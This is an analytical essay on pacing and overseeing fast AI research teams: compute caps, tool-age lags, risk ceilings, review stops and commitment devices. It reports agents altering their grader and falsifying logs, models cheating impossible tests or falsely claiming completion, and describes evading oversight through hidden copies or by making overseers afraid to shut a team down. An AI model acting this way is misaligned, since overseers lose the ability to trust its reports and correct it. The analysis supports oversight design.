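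Safety research is harder to check, because much of it also improves capability. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used compute meant for safety research to improve capability would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might avoid experiments on the company's most advanced code, which could make their safety work less useful. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the rules seemed to work.

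Cutting the research share delays progress by less than one might expect. In Gan's model of three labs, halving it from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.1. Research capacity grows exponentially as the lab gets more compute, so the total amount of capacity that the lab has used by month *T* is proportional to

*x*^*ε* × (e^(*γT*) − 1)

Here *x* is the research share, *ε* is how strongly research speed responds to compute, and *γ* is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. Better models also speed up research, but that boost depends only on the capability the lab has reached, so it is the same whatever the share. The lab therefore needs the same total to finish at any share. If it would finish in *T*₀ months with a share of *x*₀, then with a share of *x* it finishes in *T* months, where

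e^(*γT*) = 1 + (*x*₀/*x*)^*ε* × (e^(*γT*₀) − 1)

Gan sets *ε* at one half, which means that a lab needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. Compute doubles every 6 months, so research capacity doubles every 12, and e^(*γT*) is the same as 2^(*T*/12). For a halved share, the formula becomes

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √2 × (2^1.5 − 1) ≈ 3.59

which gives *T* ≈ 22.1 months. If research speed were proportional to compute, and compute did not grow, halving the share would have doubled the time to 36 months. Diminishing returns bring that down to 25.5 months, and growth in compute does the rest.

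| Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 18 months |
| 25% | 22.1 months |
| 10% | 28.2 months |
| 5% | 33.1 months |
| 1% | 45.6 months |

The AI Futures Project's minimum shares leave 5% of compute for capability research. By this formula, that would delay the end of the takeoff by about 15 months. But the project assumes that the published safety research would help capability as much as another 5% of compute, which would raise the effective share to 10% and shorten the delay to about 10 months.

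A company can also recover some of its speed by buying more chips, since the rule limits only the share of compute used for research. An absolute limit on research compute would prevent that, but it would put the company at a greater disadvantage against a rival not bound by the rule, because the gap would widen as the rival added chips.

### The age of the research tools

As an alternative to minimum shares, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them. The rule would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own aims.

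The nine-month lag has little effect if AI improves slowly but a large effect if it improves fast, because models then gain much more ability in that time. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development can therefore accept the rule without expecting to lose much.

An inspector would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Companies could relabel their work as safety research or testing to qualify for exemptions, and the AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to exploit. Regulators would also need to decide whether updating an old model resets its age.

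For a team of AI agents, the rule limits which agents the team can include. At *s* = 100, a team does 75 years of work in nine calendar months, so its newest agents could be up to 75 years of research behind those of a rival not bound by the rule. A team of emulations would lose only its newest software tools, and its members could still think as fast as before.

### The risk incurred each month

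In the long term, the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk itself. Several independent assessors would get the same access to each company as an employee and estimate the danger from its plans for the coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require the company to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is an enormous risk to allow. By comparison, American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour.

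The 1% figure comes from the worked example behind Gan's main inputs. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would produce a total risk of about 42% over 18 months. If they slowed down and took 30 months at the same monthly risk, the total would be about 59%. A monthly limit therefore needs a limit on total risk as well.

A limit on risk gives companies reasons to take safety measures besides slowing down. They could switch to a design that is safer but ten times less efficient. If they caught a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, they would have to withdraw it to bring their risk back down. A risk limit could also put more of the delay in the later stages, whereas a constant share of compute adds most of its extra time while AI systems are still fairly weak.

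No instrument measures existential risk, however, so assessors have to rely on judgement. Companies will press them to find that their systems are safe. A hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove bias. Misreported compute is easier to expose than a biased assessment. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, already publishes a risk report on leading companies, but it contains no numerical estimates of risk.

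### Promising safety and limiting the delay

A team that promises to stay below a risk limit may also have to promise not to fall too far behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out when one lab can keep both promises. The ceiling is a maximum monthly hazard, and the deadline is a maximum delay for every capability milestone, which stands in for the lead over a rival. Whether the lab can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

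Gan's main scenario sets the hazard ceiling at 0.0492 a month for the industry, or about 1.6% per company. Without any safety knowledge, operating the most capable model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, so safety research must reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. At the productivity Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's guesses, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab puts all its compute into safety, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

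The lab has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. It can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as Gan estimates. No schedule of pauses or slowdowns can change this, because the lab needs the knowledge before it can finish safely.

A policy that Gan calls "learn-then-replay" can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the estimate. It has two phases:

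- For 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and does not improve its models. Its stock of compute quadruples in the meantime.
- The lab then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late. With four times the compute, it needs only 12.5% for capability research instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety.

At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If regulators had strong enough evidence to rule out any productivity below Gan's estimate, the lab could meet the promise by learning for 7.5 months and then giving customers 39% of its compute, which would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1%. Gan's results don't show whether any policy works for productivities between 0.57 and 0.69.

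Learn-then-replay relies on early safety knowledge staying useful. If half of that knowledge stops working as models become more capable, the policy needs safety research to be more productive than Gan estimates. A short lead also raises the required productivity. With two months of permitted delay instead of twelve, as in the running example, Gan's formulas require a productivity of at least 0.86 under any policy and about 1.2 under learn-then-replay. A team with a 60-day lead should probably not promise both.

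The AI Futures Project favours delay in the later stages, when more capable AI systems can help with safety research and the danger is greater. In Gan's scenario, early delay is better because the safety knowledge gained protects every later stage and the existing models are not yet very dangerous. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed compute going to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe in that scenario from 75% to 15%. Pausing at the start remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. If half of the early knowledge also loses its value, the best start moves to the tenth month, but this improves on starting at once by only 3 percentage points.

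The choice between a risk ceiling and a fixed rule about compute or tools depends on whether the public would rather be uncertain about the delay or about the risk. A fixed rule makes the delay predictable. Under a risk ceiling, the delay varies with productivity. A ceiling that uses 12 months of lead at Gan's estimate of productivity would use 25 months at half that productivity and 52 at a quarter.

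Fixed rules can raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing, because delay then only adds exposure. In that case, minimum compute shares that use up a year of lead would raise the chance by 5.4 percentage points, and a lag on research tools that uses up a year of lead would raise it by 16.8 points.

### Caps that respond to evidence

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a conditional cap. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds. It would give a company incentives to move resources out of that research only after the company crossed a threshold. The company could move those resources into new uses for existing AI, into safety, or into protecting society from AI's effects. Even with the cap, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

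The Institute for Progress hopes that definite thresholds will help people with different forecasts compromise. Those who expect slow progress can agree to a rule they think will never apply. But the institute leaves the choice of thresholds to later analysis, and any threshold will be hard to apply in time. The AI Futures Project warns that, by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached a milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. In the running example, if an overseer takes 14 days to confirm that the team has crossed a threshold, 3.8 years pass for the team.

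*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to let a cap change with the evidence. In the model, a firm decides each period how far to scale up a technology that may be harmful, and it can't scale back down. People can learn about the danger by scaling up, which may do permanent damage, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but gives too little weight to public harm, or stands to gain too much from success.

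At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows by then, and makes that the maximum. The firm can go slower without penalty. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an "adaptive speed limit" and prove that no other rule gives the public a better guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants.

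If the firm has no private information, the regulator can do no better than controlling the technology directly, and a cap achieves the same result. A firm that knows more than the regulator might choose to go slower than the cap allows. Because the firm is keener on the technology than the public is, the public also gains from the delay if the firm's private information makes it hold back.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule that offers such a guarantee and that the regulator will never have reason to replace. The regulator therefore doesn't have to bind itself in advance, which removes one common weakness of promises. With a fixed cap of 10, new evidence could easily make the overseer want a different number.

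The model has no rival, and the regulator revises the cap in every period. An overseer who can revise it only every 14 days has to choose a cap that will still be safe after up to 1,400 days of work. A rival would also change what the regulator would do if it controlled the technology itself, so the best available cap might be much looser than safety alone would suggest.

### Stock exchanges that slowed every trader

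Stock markets are a rare example of speed limits in a competitive field. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through about 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay makes it harder for the fastest traders to exploit prices that are about to change. IEX has operated as a full exchange since 2016, but its share of American stock trading has stayed at a few percent. NYSE American introduced a similar delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

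Batch auctions go further by collecting orders for a short time and then matching them all at one price, so a trader gains little by arriving a few microseconds earlier. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim made a well-known case for them in 2015. No large American exchange has made them its main form of trading throughout the day, and they remain a small part of the European market. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which had long used them, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

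Slow venues can therefore keep some business without taking most of it from fast ones. Research teams that slow down will probably find it harder to hold their place. A delay of 350 microseconds makes practically no difference to an ordinary investor and offers some protection, which gives some customers a reason to choose it. A team that slows from 100 to 10 gives up nine-tenths of its speed. An exchange can also stay in business with a few percent of the market, while a research team that comes second may have no say in how anyone uses the winner's discovery.

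### When the rival has no cap

In the running example, a cap of 10 allows 67 days if the rival can keep up its speed without help, but real rivals often copy the leader. The AI Futures Project estimates that China's AI developers are 4 to 8 months behind America's, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because they learn so much from American models and methods. This implies that on their own they would move at a third to two-thirds of the current American pace.

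If half the rival's speed in the example came from copying, and the team's slowdown left it with little to copy, the rival would work at 50 instead of 100 and the lead would last 150 days. This only works if the rival can't steal what the team has already discovered, so the AI Futures Project wants American companies to improve their security quickly while they hold back on capability.

If the rival is willing to match the cap, running speed and compute shares are the easiest limits for it to check, since auditors can count updates and chips. A low estimate of risk would reassure the rival much less, because it would have to trust the assessors' judgement as well as their honesty. A limit on the age of research tools is between these in ease of checking, because training dates are recorded but someone still has to decide which work counts as research.

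If the rival refuses any limit, the team could make its own cap temporary. The AI Futures Project suggests that American companies could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. In the running example, a team that planned to lift its cap of 10 when its lead fell to 14 days would do so after 51 days. But a close race is most likely to make the team lift its cap near the end, when the research is most dangerous. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the total hazard at full speed comes in the last 3 of the 18 months.

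Those 51 days would give the overseer time for three 14-day decisions. Over those three decisions, the cap would use up about 38 days of lead, and the team would do 420 days of work while the overseer deliberated. Stopping the team completely for each decision would use up 42 days of lead, but the team would do no unreviewed work. Stopping seems better for an overseer with a few important decisions to make.

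## Scheduling stops for review

The rules for a mandated synchronization point must specify when the team stops, what it hands over, who decides whether it may continue, and what happens if nobody answers. OpenAI has published some of the most detailed rules so far, though it imposes them on itself. A mandated stop would be imposed from outside, but much of the procedure could be the same.

### What sets off a stop

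A calendar date is the simplest trigger. Overseers can book reviewers months in advance, and outsiders can check whether the team stopped on the day. But a faster team does more unreviewed work between dates. Under European Union rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A team working at *s* = 100 would do 50 years of work in six months.

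A stop could instead come after a fixed amount of subjective time, such as one year. Reviewers would then face about the same amount of material each time, and the team would have the same subjective time to drift between reviews, however fast it runs. Someone has to track that time, and for emulations the meter that enforces a speed cap could do it. AI agents may each work for only a few hours, so their meter would have to add up the work of all of them. A team that controlled its own meter could delay a review by undercounting.

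An event such as an alarm, a new capability, or a plan to do something irreversible can also trigger a stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one such trigger. Automated monitors track what OpenAI's models do with software tools, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. At *s* = 100, the two periods together are long enough for four days' work.

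Stops triggered by events use up the lead only when there is something to decide, but people have to agree that the event has happened. OpenAI's leaders proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A team could use those techniques to become much more capable without triggering a stop.

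Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* why AI agents need more than one kind of supervision. Approving every action removes the independence that makes agents useful, while reviewing patterns of behavior may reveal harm only after many small steps have caused it. They want people to set rules in advance, including when an agent must hand back control, then inspect its logs and revise the rules. For an accelerated team, this suggests stopping for review after each subjective year, or sooner if a listed event occurs.

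### What the team hands over

Fourteen days is too short for anyone to read everything a team produces in a year. The overseer needs an argument that reviewers can test, and raw records to test it against.

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before developers continue any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on the most advanced models. The company regards full safety cases as a long-term goal, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

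In a safety case for a synchronization point, the team would have to argue that its work is safe now and that it can safely continue for another subjective year, even though neither it nor the overseer knows what it will discover in that time.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (a Chinese news report on the guidelines), describes the rest of OpenAI's procedure. Someone else writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the documents, and each of them can veto the run. If a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw later undermines the safety case, OpenAI would immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run.

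thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure that this would be enough but thinks it would be far better than present practice if OpenAI really did all of it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from there to the public. It acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing releases.

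The team should not write the only account of its own work. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that during the 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. They want the system that monitors an agent to write the agent's log. They also want a record of who supplied the evidence for each important decision, who challenged it beforehand, who made it, whether anyone could still undo it, and what happened afterwards.

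### Who decides

OpenAI's procedure gives a veto to leaders including a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Giving each of them a veto makes a dangerous run less likely to go ahead, but it also holds up more safe ones. Suppose each of three reviewers would catch a dangerous run half the time. If they judged independently, at least one would object in 87.5% of cases. If each also objected to one safe run in ten, the three together would hold up 27% of safe runs. In practice, three executives with the same employer and the same competitors are unlikely to judge independently.

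Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the power to stop work to a supervisor whom the laboratory does not pay directly and cannot dismiss. Concerns would go first to a senior person in the laboratory, then to its board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If each step took three days, a team at *s* = 100 could do 900 days of work during the process if it kept working. The team should therefore stay stopped until the dispute is over.

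### When nobody answers

In the United States, a company may generally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the regulator objects, but it may not sell the drug until the regulator approves it. OpenAI's guidelines follow the stricter of these two defaults, so training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

If an overseer's silence means that the team may go on, the overseer can't block the work through neglect. But the team then benefits when the overseer falls behind, and it could cause this by handing over more than anyone can read. If silence means that the team stays stopped, the team has a reason to be brief and clear. But an overseer who doesn't want to refuse openly can then fail to answer, and the team loses a day of its lead for each day without a decision.

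One compromise would let the team resume reversible work if the deadline passes without an answer. Publishing results, releasing software or altering members' minds would still need explicit approval. This works for tasks such as checking old results, but it's risky for open-ended research, because a team that discovers something dangerous can't easily forget it. For that kind of work, the team should stay stopped until it gets approval.

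### The average speed of a team that keeps stopping

Suppose that a team stops after every *T* days of subjective time and waits *L* calendar days for a decision, where *L* is now the overseer's delay rather than the lead. The work takes *T*/*s* calendar days, so a full cycle of work and waiting takes *T*/*s* + *L*. The team's effective speed is the work it does in a cycle divided by the length of the cycle:

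effective speed = *T* / (*T*/*s* + *L*)

If *T* is one year and *L* is 14 days, a team at *s* = 100 works for 3.65 days and then waits for 14. It does 365 days of work in 17.65 calendar days, an average of 20.7 days of work per calendar day.

| Speed-up while working | Working time in each cycle | Share of time spent working | Effective speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 36.5 days | 72% | 7.2 |
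| 100 | 3.65 days | 21% | 20.7 |
| 1,000 | 9 hours | 2.5% | 25.4 |

The team's average speed can't exceed *T*/*L*, or about 26 times normal, however fast it runs between stops. Raising its running speed from 100 to 1,000 times normal increases the average by less than a quarter. At the higher speed, the team's hardware would stand idle more than 97% of the time unless someone else could use it. Stops set by subjective time therefore cap the team's average speed and remove most of the reward for running faster.

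Calendar stops don't have this effect. A team that works for 30 calendar days and then waits for 14 averages 68% of its full speed, whatever that speed is. It would average 68 at *s* = 100 and 682 at *s* = 1,000.

Under subjective stops, the team gains more from a quicker overseer than from faster hardware. Doubling the team's speed from 100 to 200 raises its average speed from 20.7 to 23.1, while halving the overseer's delay raises it to 34.3. This gives the team a good reason to write clear reports, but also a reason to press for hasty reviews.

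Longer intervals between stops would also raise the average, but the extra reading would offset some of the gain. If the team stopped every ten years and the overseer still took 14 days, the team would average 72. But if a yearly review takes 4 days to convene the overseer and reach a decision and 10 days to read the work, a review of ten years' work would take 104 days, and the team would average only 26. That is about a quarter faster than with yearly stops, but the team would have ten times as long to drift between reviews.

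The team could also get around the limit by working on something else while it waits. At *s* = 100, each cycle lasts almost five times as long as the work in it, so five projects with staggered reviews would keep the team busy nearly all the time. The overseer would be running several reviews at once, and the team's members would drift as fast as if they never stopped. To prevent this, the meter has to count everything the team does, and a stop has to apply to all of it.

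### Can the reviewers judge the work?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that using AI agents to research how to make their successors safe could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work. Much of this research, such as deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a stronger one, lacks clear criteria for success, and people judge it in systematically flawed ways.

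In this kind of research, mistakes by AI agents may be harder to find than mistakes by people. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher probably wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Eventually they may rely on arguments that no human can follow.

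Some of the problem is already visible in superseded models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those lies are fairly easy to catch because a program can check whether code works, but no program can check whether a safety argument is sound.

Emulations would probably make mistakes that are more familiar. But if they learned which arguments their reviewers accept and wrote more arguments like those, their remaining errors would also be concentrated in places the reviewers don't check.

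Adding reviewers helps less if they share blind spots. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five reviewers misses a certain flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they instead think exactly alike in a quarter of cases, all five miss it about once in 20, and adding more reviewers of the same kind won't improve that. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI systems than for people, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. The problem would be no smaller for copies of one emulated person.

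The same difficulty arises when reviewers divide a large safety case into parts they can judge. They may assess every part correctly and still be too confident in the whole if several parts rest on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues know of no good method for combining evidence whose errors overlap.

An overseer could test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the work. If they find only 6 of 20, they are probably missing most of the real errors too. A high score would be less informative, because people would plant only the kinds of error they had thought of, and reviewers could still miss others.

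### Reviewers at intermediate speeds

Reviewers could run faster than the public but slower than the team. If the reading takes 10 days at normal speed, reviewers at 10 times normal speed can finish it in one. With 4 days for the overseer to deliberate, the delay falls from 14 days to 5, and the team's average speed rises from 20.7 to 42 times normal. If the reviewers return to normal speed between reviews, they live through about two years in each calendar year, so they have much less time than the team to drift from the public.

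The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a longer chain of supervision in *Superintelligence* (2014). Every two workers have one supervisor, and every two supervisors have one of their own, with a small number of humans at the top. Each supervisor may be somewhat less capable than the minds below it, but it can record everything they do, pause them, and return them to an earlier state. Because each layer is half the size of the one below, the supervisors together don't outnumber the workers.

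The same design could bridge a gap in speed. If each layer also ran at half the speed of the one below, and cost rose in proportion to speed, supervision would add only a third to the cost of the team. Six layers would reduce the speed from 100 to about 1.6. But the sixth layer would do only about one four-thousandth as much thinking as the team, and it would see the work only after five other layers had summarised it, so errors that the lowest supervisors overlooked would probably never reach it.

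Bostrom also wonders whether such a hierarchy would be stable. If the humans at the top found that most of the capable members had become corrupt and tried to undo their enhancements, those members might resist. He thinks control could be easier in software than in a human society, because supervisors can have powers no human government has had.

Commercial pressure may favour the opposite arrangement, with managers who run faster than their subordinates. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, mentions that Hanson has studied which employees would run at which speeds in an economy of emulations. One argument for fast managers is that if 50 people are waiting for one person's decision, speeding up that person costs much less than the saved time is worth. But a fast manager has more time to drift than the people they manage. A company that wants quick coordination and a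 public that wants an answerable team will therefore disagree about who should have the fastest hardware.

### Unenhanced copies as judges

Some of the most consequential decisions will be about modifying the team members' minds. Bostrom suggests that emulations could make these changes in small steps, with their peers judging each one. A few members receive an enhancement first. A panel of members who haven't had it then studies the effects, and the others receive it only when the panel is satisfied that it doesn't corrupt anyone's motives. Any members it corrupts get no more enhancements and take no part in key decisions, at least until the team has advanced enough to reintegrate them safely.

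If the panel runs at the team's speed, it needs little calendar time. At *s* = 100, a trial that lasts a subjective year takes 3.65 calendar days, even if the whole team stops for it. A team with a 60-day lead could stop for 16 such trials without losing that lead, but for only four 14-day reviews. In a close race, this may be the only kind of thorough review that a team can repeat without falling behind.

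Bostrom recognises that the panel's tests are a weak point. The panel can validate them only on minds of existing ability, but has to use them on more capable ones, who may hide their aims while they know someone is watching. Small steps and long trials reduce this risk, though he warns that they could disadvantage a project in a race. He would also keep members under review through many later rounds, with unmodified originals on the panel, in case a subtle flaw takes time to appear.

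However, even an unmodified panel member's opinions would probably change after 50 subjective years with the team. The panel could tell the overseer whether an enhancement had changed someone compared with the rest of the team, but it would be much less likely to notice that the whole team's opinions had moved away from the public's.

### Two published clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to see whether review is keeping up with development. For each new generation of AI system, a laboratory would publish how long it took to build and how long an independent team with full access took to check it. The reviewers would define the check before starting, so that it has a clear end. An outside supervisor would time both, because a laboratory could start timing the build late or declare a review complete too soon.

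In the running example, with a stop after each subjective year, the team would build for 3.65 calendar days and the overseer would take 14 to check the work. That gap does no harm if the team waits, but if the team keeps working during the reviews, the overseer falls further behind with each one.

Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about what they call review debt than about the ratio between the clocks. They don't treat any ratio as safe or unsafe, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. Review debt builds up when a developer starts on the next system before anyone has properly assessed the problems in the last one. Their remedy is for the laboratory to state in advance what reviewers must complete before the next major step, which makes it harder to lower the standard once the results are in.

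A laboratory can publish its clocks and its completion rule without waiting for competitors, and doing so reveals little about its technology. Rosenbacke and colleagues would leave binding consequences to a contract, because a laboratory that bound itself alone could fall behind its competitors. Publishing the clocks is therefore an easy first step, but until there is a contract, people can only use them to see that review is falling behind.

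### Signs of failure

A team may go on stopping for review long after the reviews have ceased to give anyone control over it. An overseer should watch for several signs:

- Approvals never change anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. Frequent stops can indicate careful supervision, but they can also indicate poor control earlier on.
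- The team takes irreversible steps between stops. If it publishes a discovery the day before a review, the overseer can only comment on it.
- Reviews always take the same time, however much work there is to read. The reviewers are probably working to the deadline and skipping whatever doesn't fit.
- Objections enter the record only after the decision. The record then suggests that someone listened to the critics, even though their objections couldn't have affected the outcome.
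- The team resubmits rejected work until it passes. If a flawed safety case has a one-in-ten chance of approval each time, ten attempts give it a 65% chance. At *s* = 100, the team can spend a subjective month on each of ten drafts in three calendar days.
- Nobody has ever used or tested the power to stop the team. The overseer should order an unannounced stop from time to time, with independent observers, to find out whether the team obeys and how long it takes.

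### If the rival does not stop

If the team in the running example stopped for 14 days after each subjective year, it would lose its 60-day lead after about 78 days, having done only five years of work. If the project needed 20 subjective years, the team could instead make four evenly spaced stops and still finish 4 days before its rival, but it would work for four subjective years at a time without review. The overseer might do better to reserve one or two stops for events such as a plan to publish.

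A law could impose waits on all of a country's developers at once, though not on their foreign rivals. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed one that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a much more capable model to develop its successor, Diario TI reports. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would also test models and could block their training or release. The wait applies only to the new model, so developers could presumably continue the research with an older one. If the older model worked half as fast, a 60-day wait would shorten the lead by 30 days, while a full stop of 60 days would use up the whole lead in the example.

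A complete stop is easier for a rival to verify than a reduced speed, because inspectors only have to confirm that the team isn't running. But they would have to watch continuously. At *s* = 100, a team that secretly worked for 8 hours during a stop would gain 33 days of work, and a hidden copy of the team on undeclared hardware could gain nearly four years in 14 days. Occasional inspections would be very unlikely to catch either.

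Stops are still partly useful even if the rival refuses to stop, because the overseer can find some of the team's mistakes and prevent it from releasing something dangerous. But they do nothing about the rival's mistakes, and each one makes the rival more likely to finish first. The overseer should then probably save its 14-day stops for irreversible decisions and use faster reviewers or panels of the team's own members for everything else.

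## Writing check-in promises that hold

A team that promises check-ins will find each one harder to keep than the last. Suppose the team in the running example has promised four 14-day stops. The first takes 23% of its 60-day lead. The second takes 30% of what is left, the third 44%, and the fourth 78%, because only 18 days remain by then. A team that was sincere when it signed may still want to skip the fourth stop.

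### Why sincere promises get broken

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan today includes a step that will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to take it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once enough houses stand there, protecting them is the best policy. People who foresee this build anyway, and the government pays for the defences even though its aims haven't changed.

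A research team gets much of the benefit of a promise early, when the public gives it money, chips and permission to start. When a check-in falls due, the team already has these things, and keeping its word only costs it time. A team that cares only about winning will keep the promise if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ cost of the check-in

A penalty that looks severe when a team signs a promise can be far too small late in a close race, when the team is most tempted to break the promise. Suppose winning the race is worth $50 billion. A stop that lowers the team's chance of winning by 1 percentage point costs it $500 million. If outsiders detect half of all breaches, a $1 billion penalty is enough to offset the gain from skipping the stop. Late in a close race, the same stop might lower the team's chance by 20 points, and the penalty would have to be $20 billion.

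Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why people can gain by giving up the freedom to change their minds. A kidnapper would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would promise silence but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess to some shameful act, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim talked. He also points out that the right to be sued is valuable, because nobody wants a contract with someone they can't hold to it.

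In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster studied how people bind their later selves. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas for release. This works because the crew have wax in their ears and can't hear the song that tempts him. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster was more doubtful that the idea applies to constitutions, because the people who write them often try to bind others. A research team's check-in promise has the same problem if later members, copies or newer AI agents never agreed to it.

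### Promises a century old

At *s* = 100, a promise made one calendar year ago is a century old for the team. Emulations who signed it could still be there, but a team of AI agents might have replaced all its original members several times.

Penalties also deter less when they are delayed. Suppose the team discounts the future by 3% per subjective year. A $1 billion fine due in one calendar year is a hundred subjective years away, so to the team it is equivalent to paying about $52 million today. If the overseer could collect after 14 days, the equivalent would be about $893 million. Minds that don't age may be more patient, but a penalty is more reliable if it arrives quickly or falls on the team's owners, who live at normal speed.

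The team also has much longer to look for loopholes than the overseer has to close them. If the overseer takes 14 days to settle what an unclear phrase means, the team can exploit it for 3.8 subjective years. The promise should therefore name someone to settle disputes and require the team to follow the stricter reading until that person rules.

### Permission that runs out

The overseer could give the team permission to work for one subjective year at a time, on hardware that shuts down unless the overseer renews the permission. The team then couldn't miss a check-in through delay or forgetfulness. With voluntary pledges, by contrast, the company can usually revise the pledge and work continues unless someone stops it.

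Permission that expires is still a weak safeguard if renewal becomes routine. An overseer who has approved fifty renewals will find it awkward to refuse the next. The team could also make the overseer afraid to shut it down, such as by letting hospitals depend on its services. To prevent this, the overseer should require the team to show at every check-in that it can pause safely, and should assign essential services to another provider.

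### Keys, money and chips

An outsider could hold a key that the team needs to restart after a check-in. Splitting the key among several people is safer. Suppose any three of five holders can restart the team, and each has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure. If they decide independently, three or more will give in about 6% of the time. If each is also unreachable 10% of the time, fewer than three will be reachable in about 1% of cases. But holders who all depend on the same funder are likely to give in together. A key also can't stop a copy of the team from running on hidden hardware.

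The team's owners could also deposit money that they lose if the team misses a check-in. The deposit has to be large enough to deter the team from skipping one near the end of the race, when the temptation is greatest, and few investors would accept a deposit that large.

Letting an outsider control the chips is more direct. The team could rent its computing power from a supplier who agrees to shut it off when the overseer asks. The supplier would lose revenue during each stop, so the contract should require payment for idle time.

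At present, chip contracts mostly encourage speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that money is committed years ahead. A company that has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them has in effect promised its suppliers that it will keep going.

### Triggers, exits and amendments

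Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall to a preset level, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. Rosenbacke and colleagues see this as a model for AI. A team could undo such a trigger by changing the test, or by arguing that an alarming result doesn't mean what everyone had expected.

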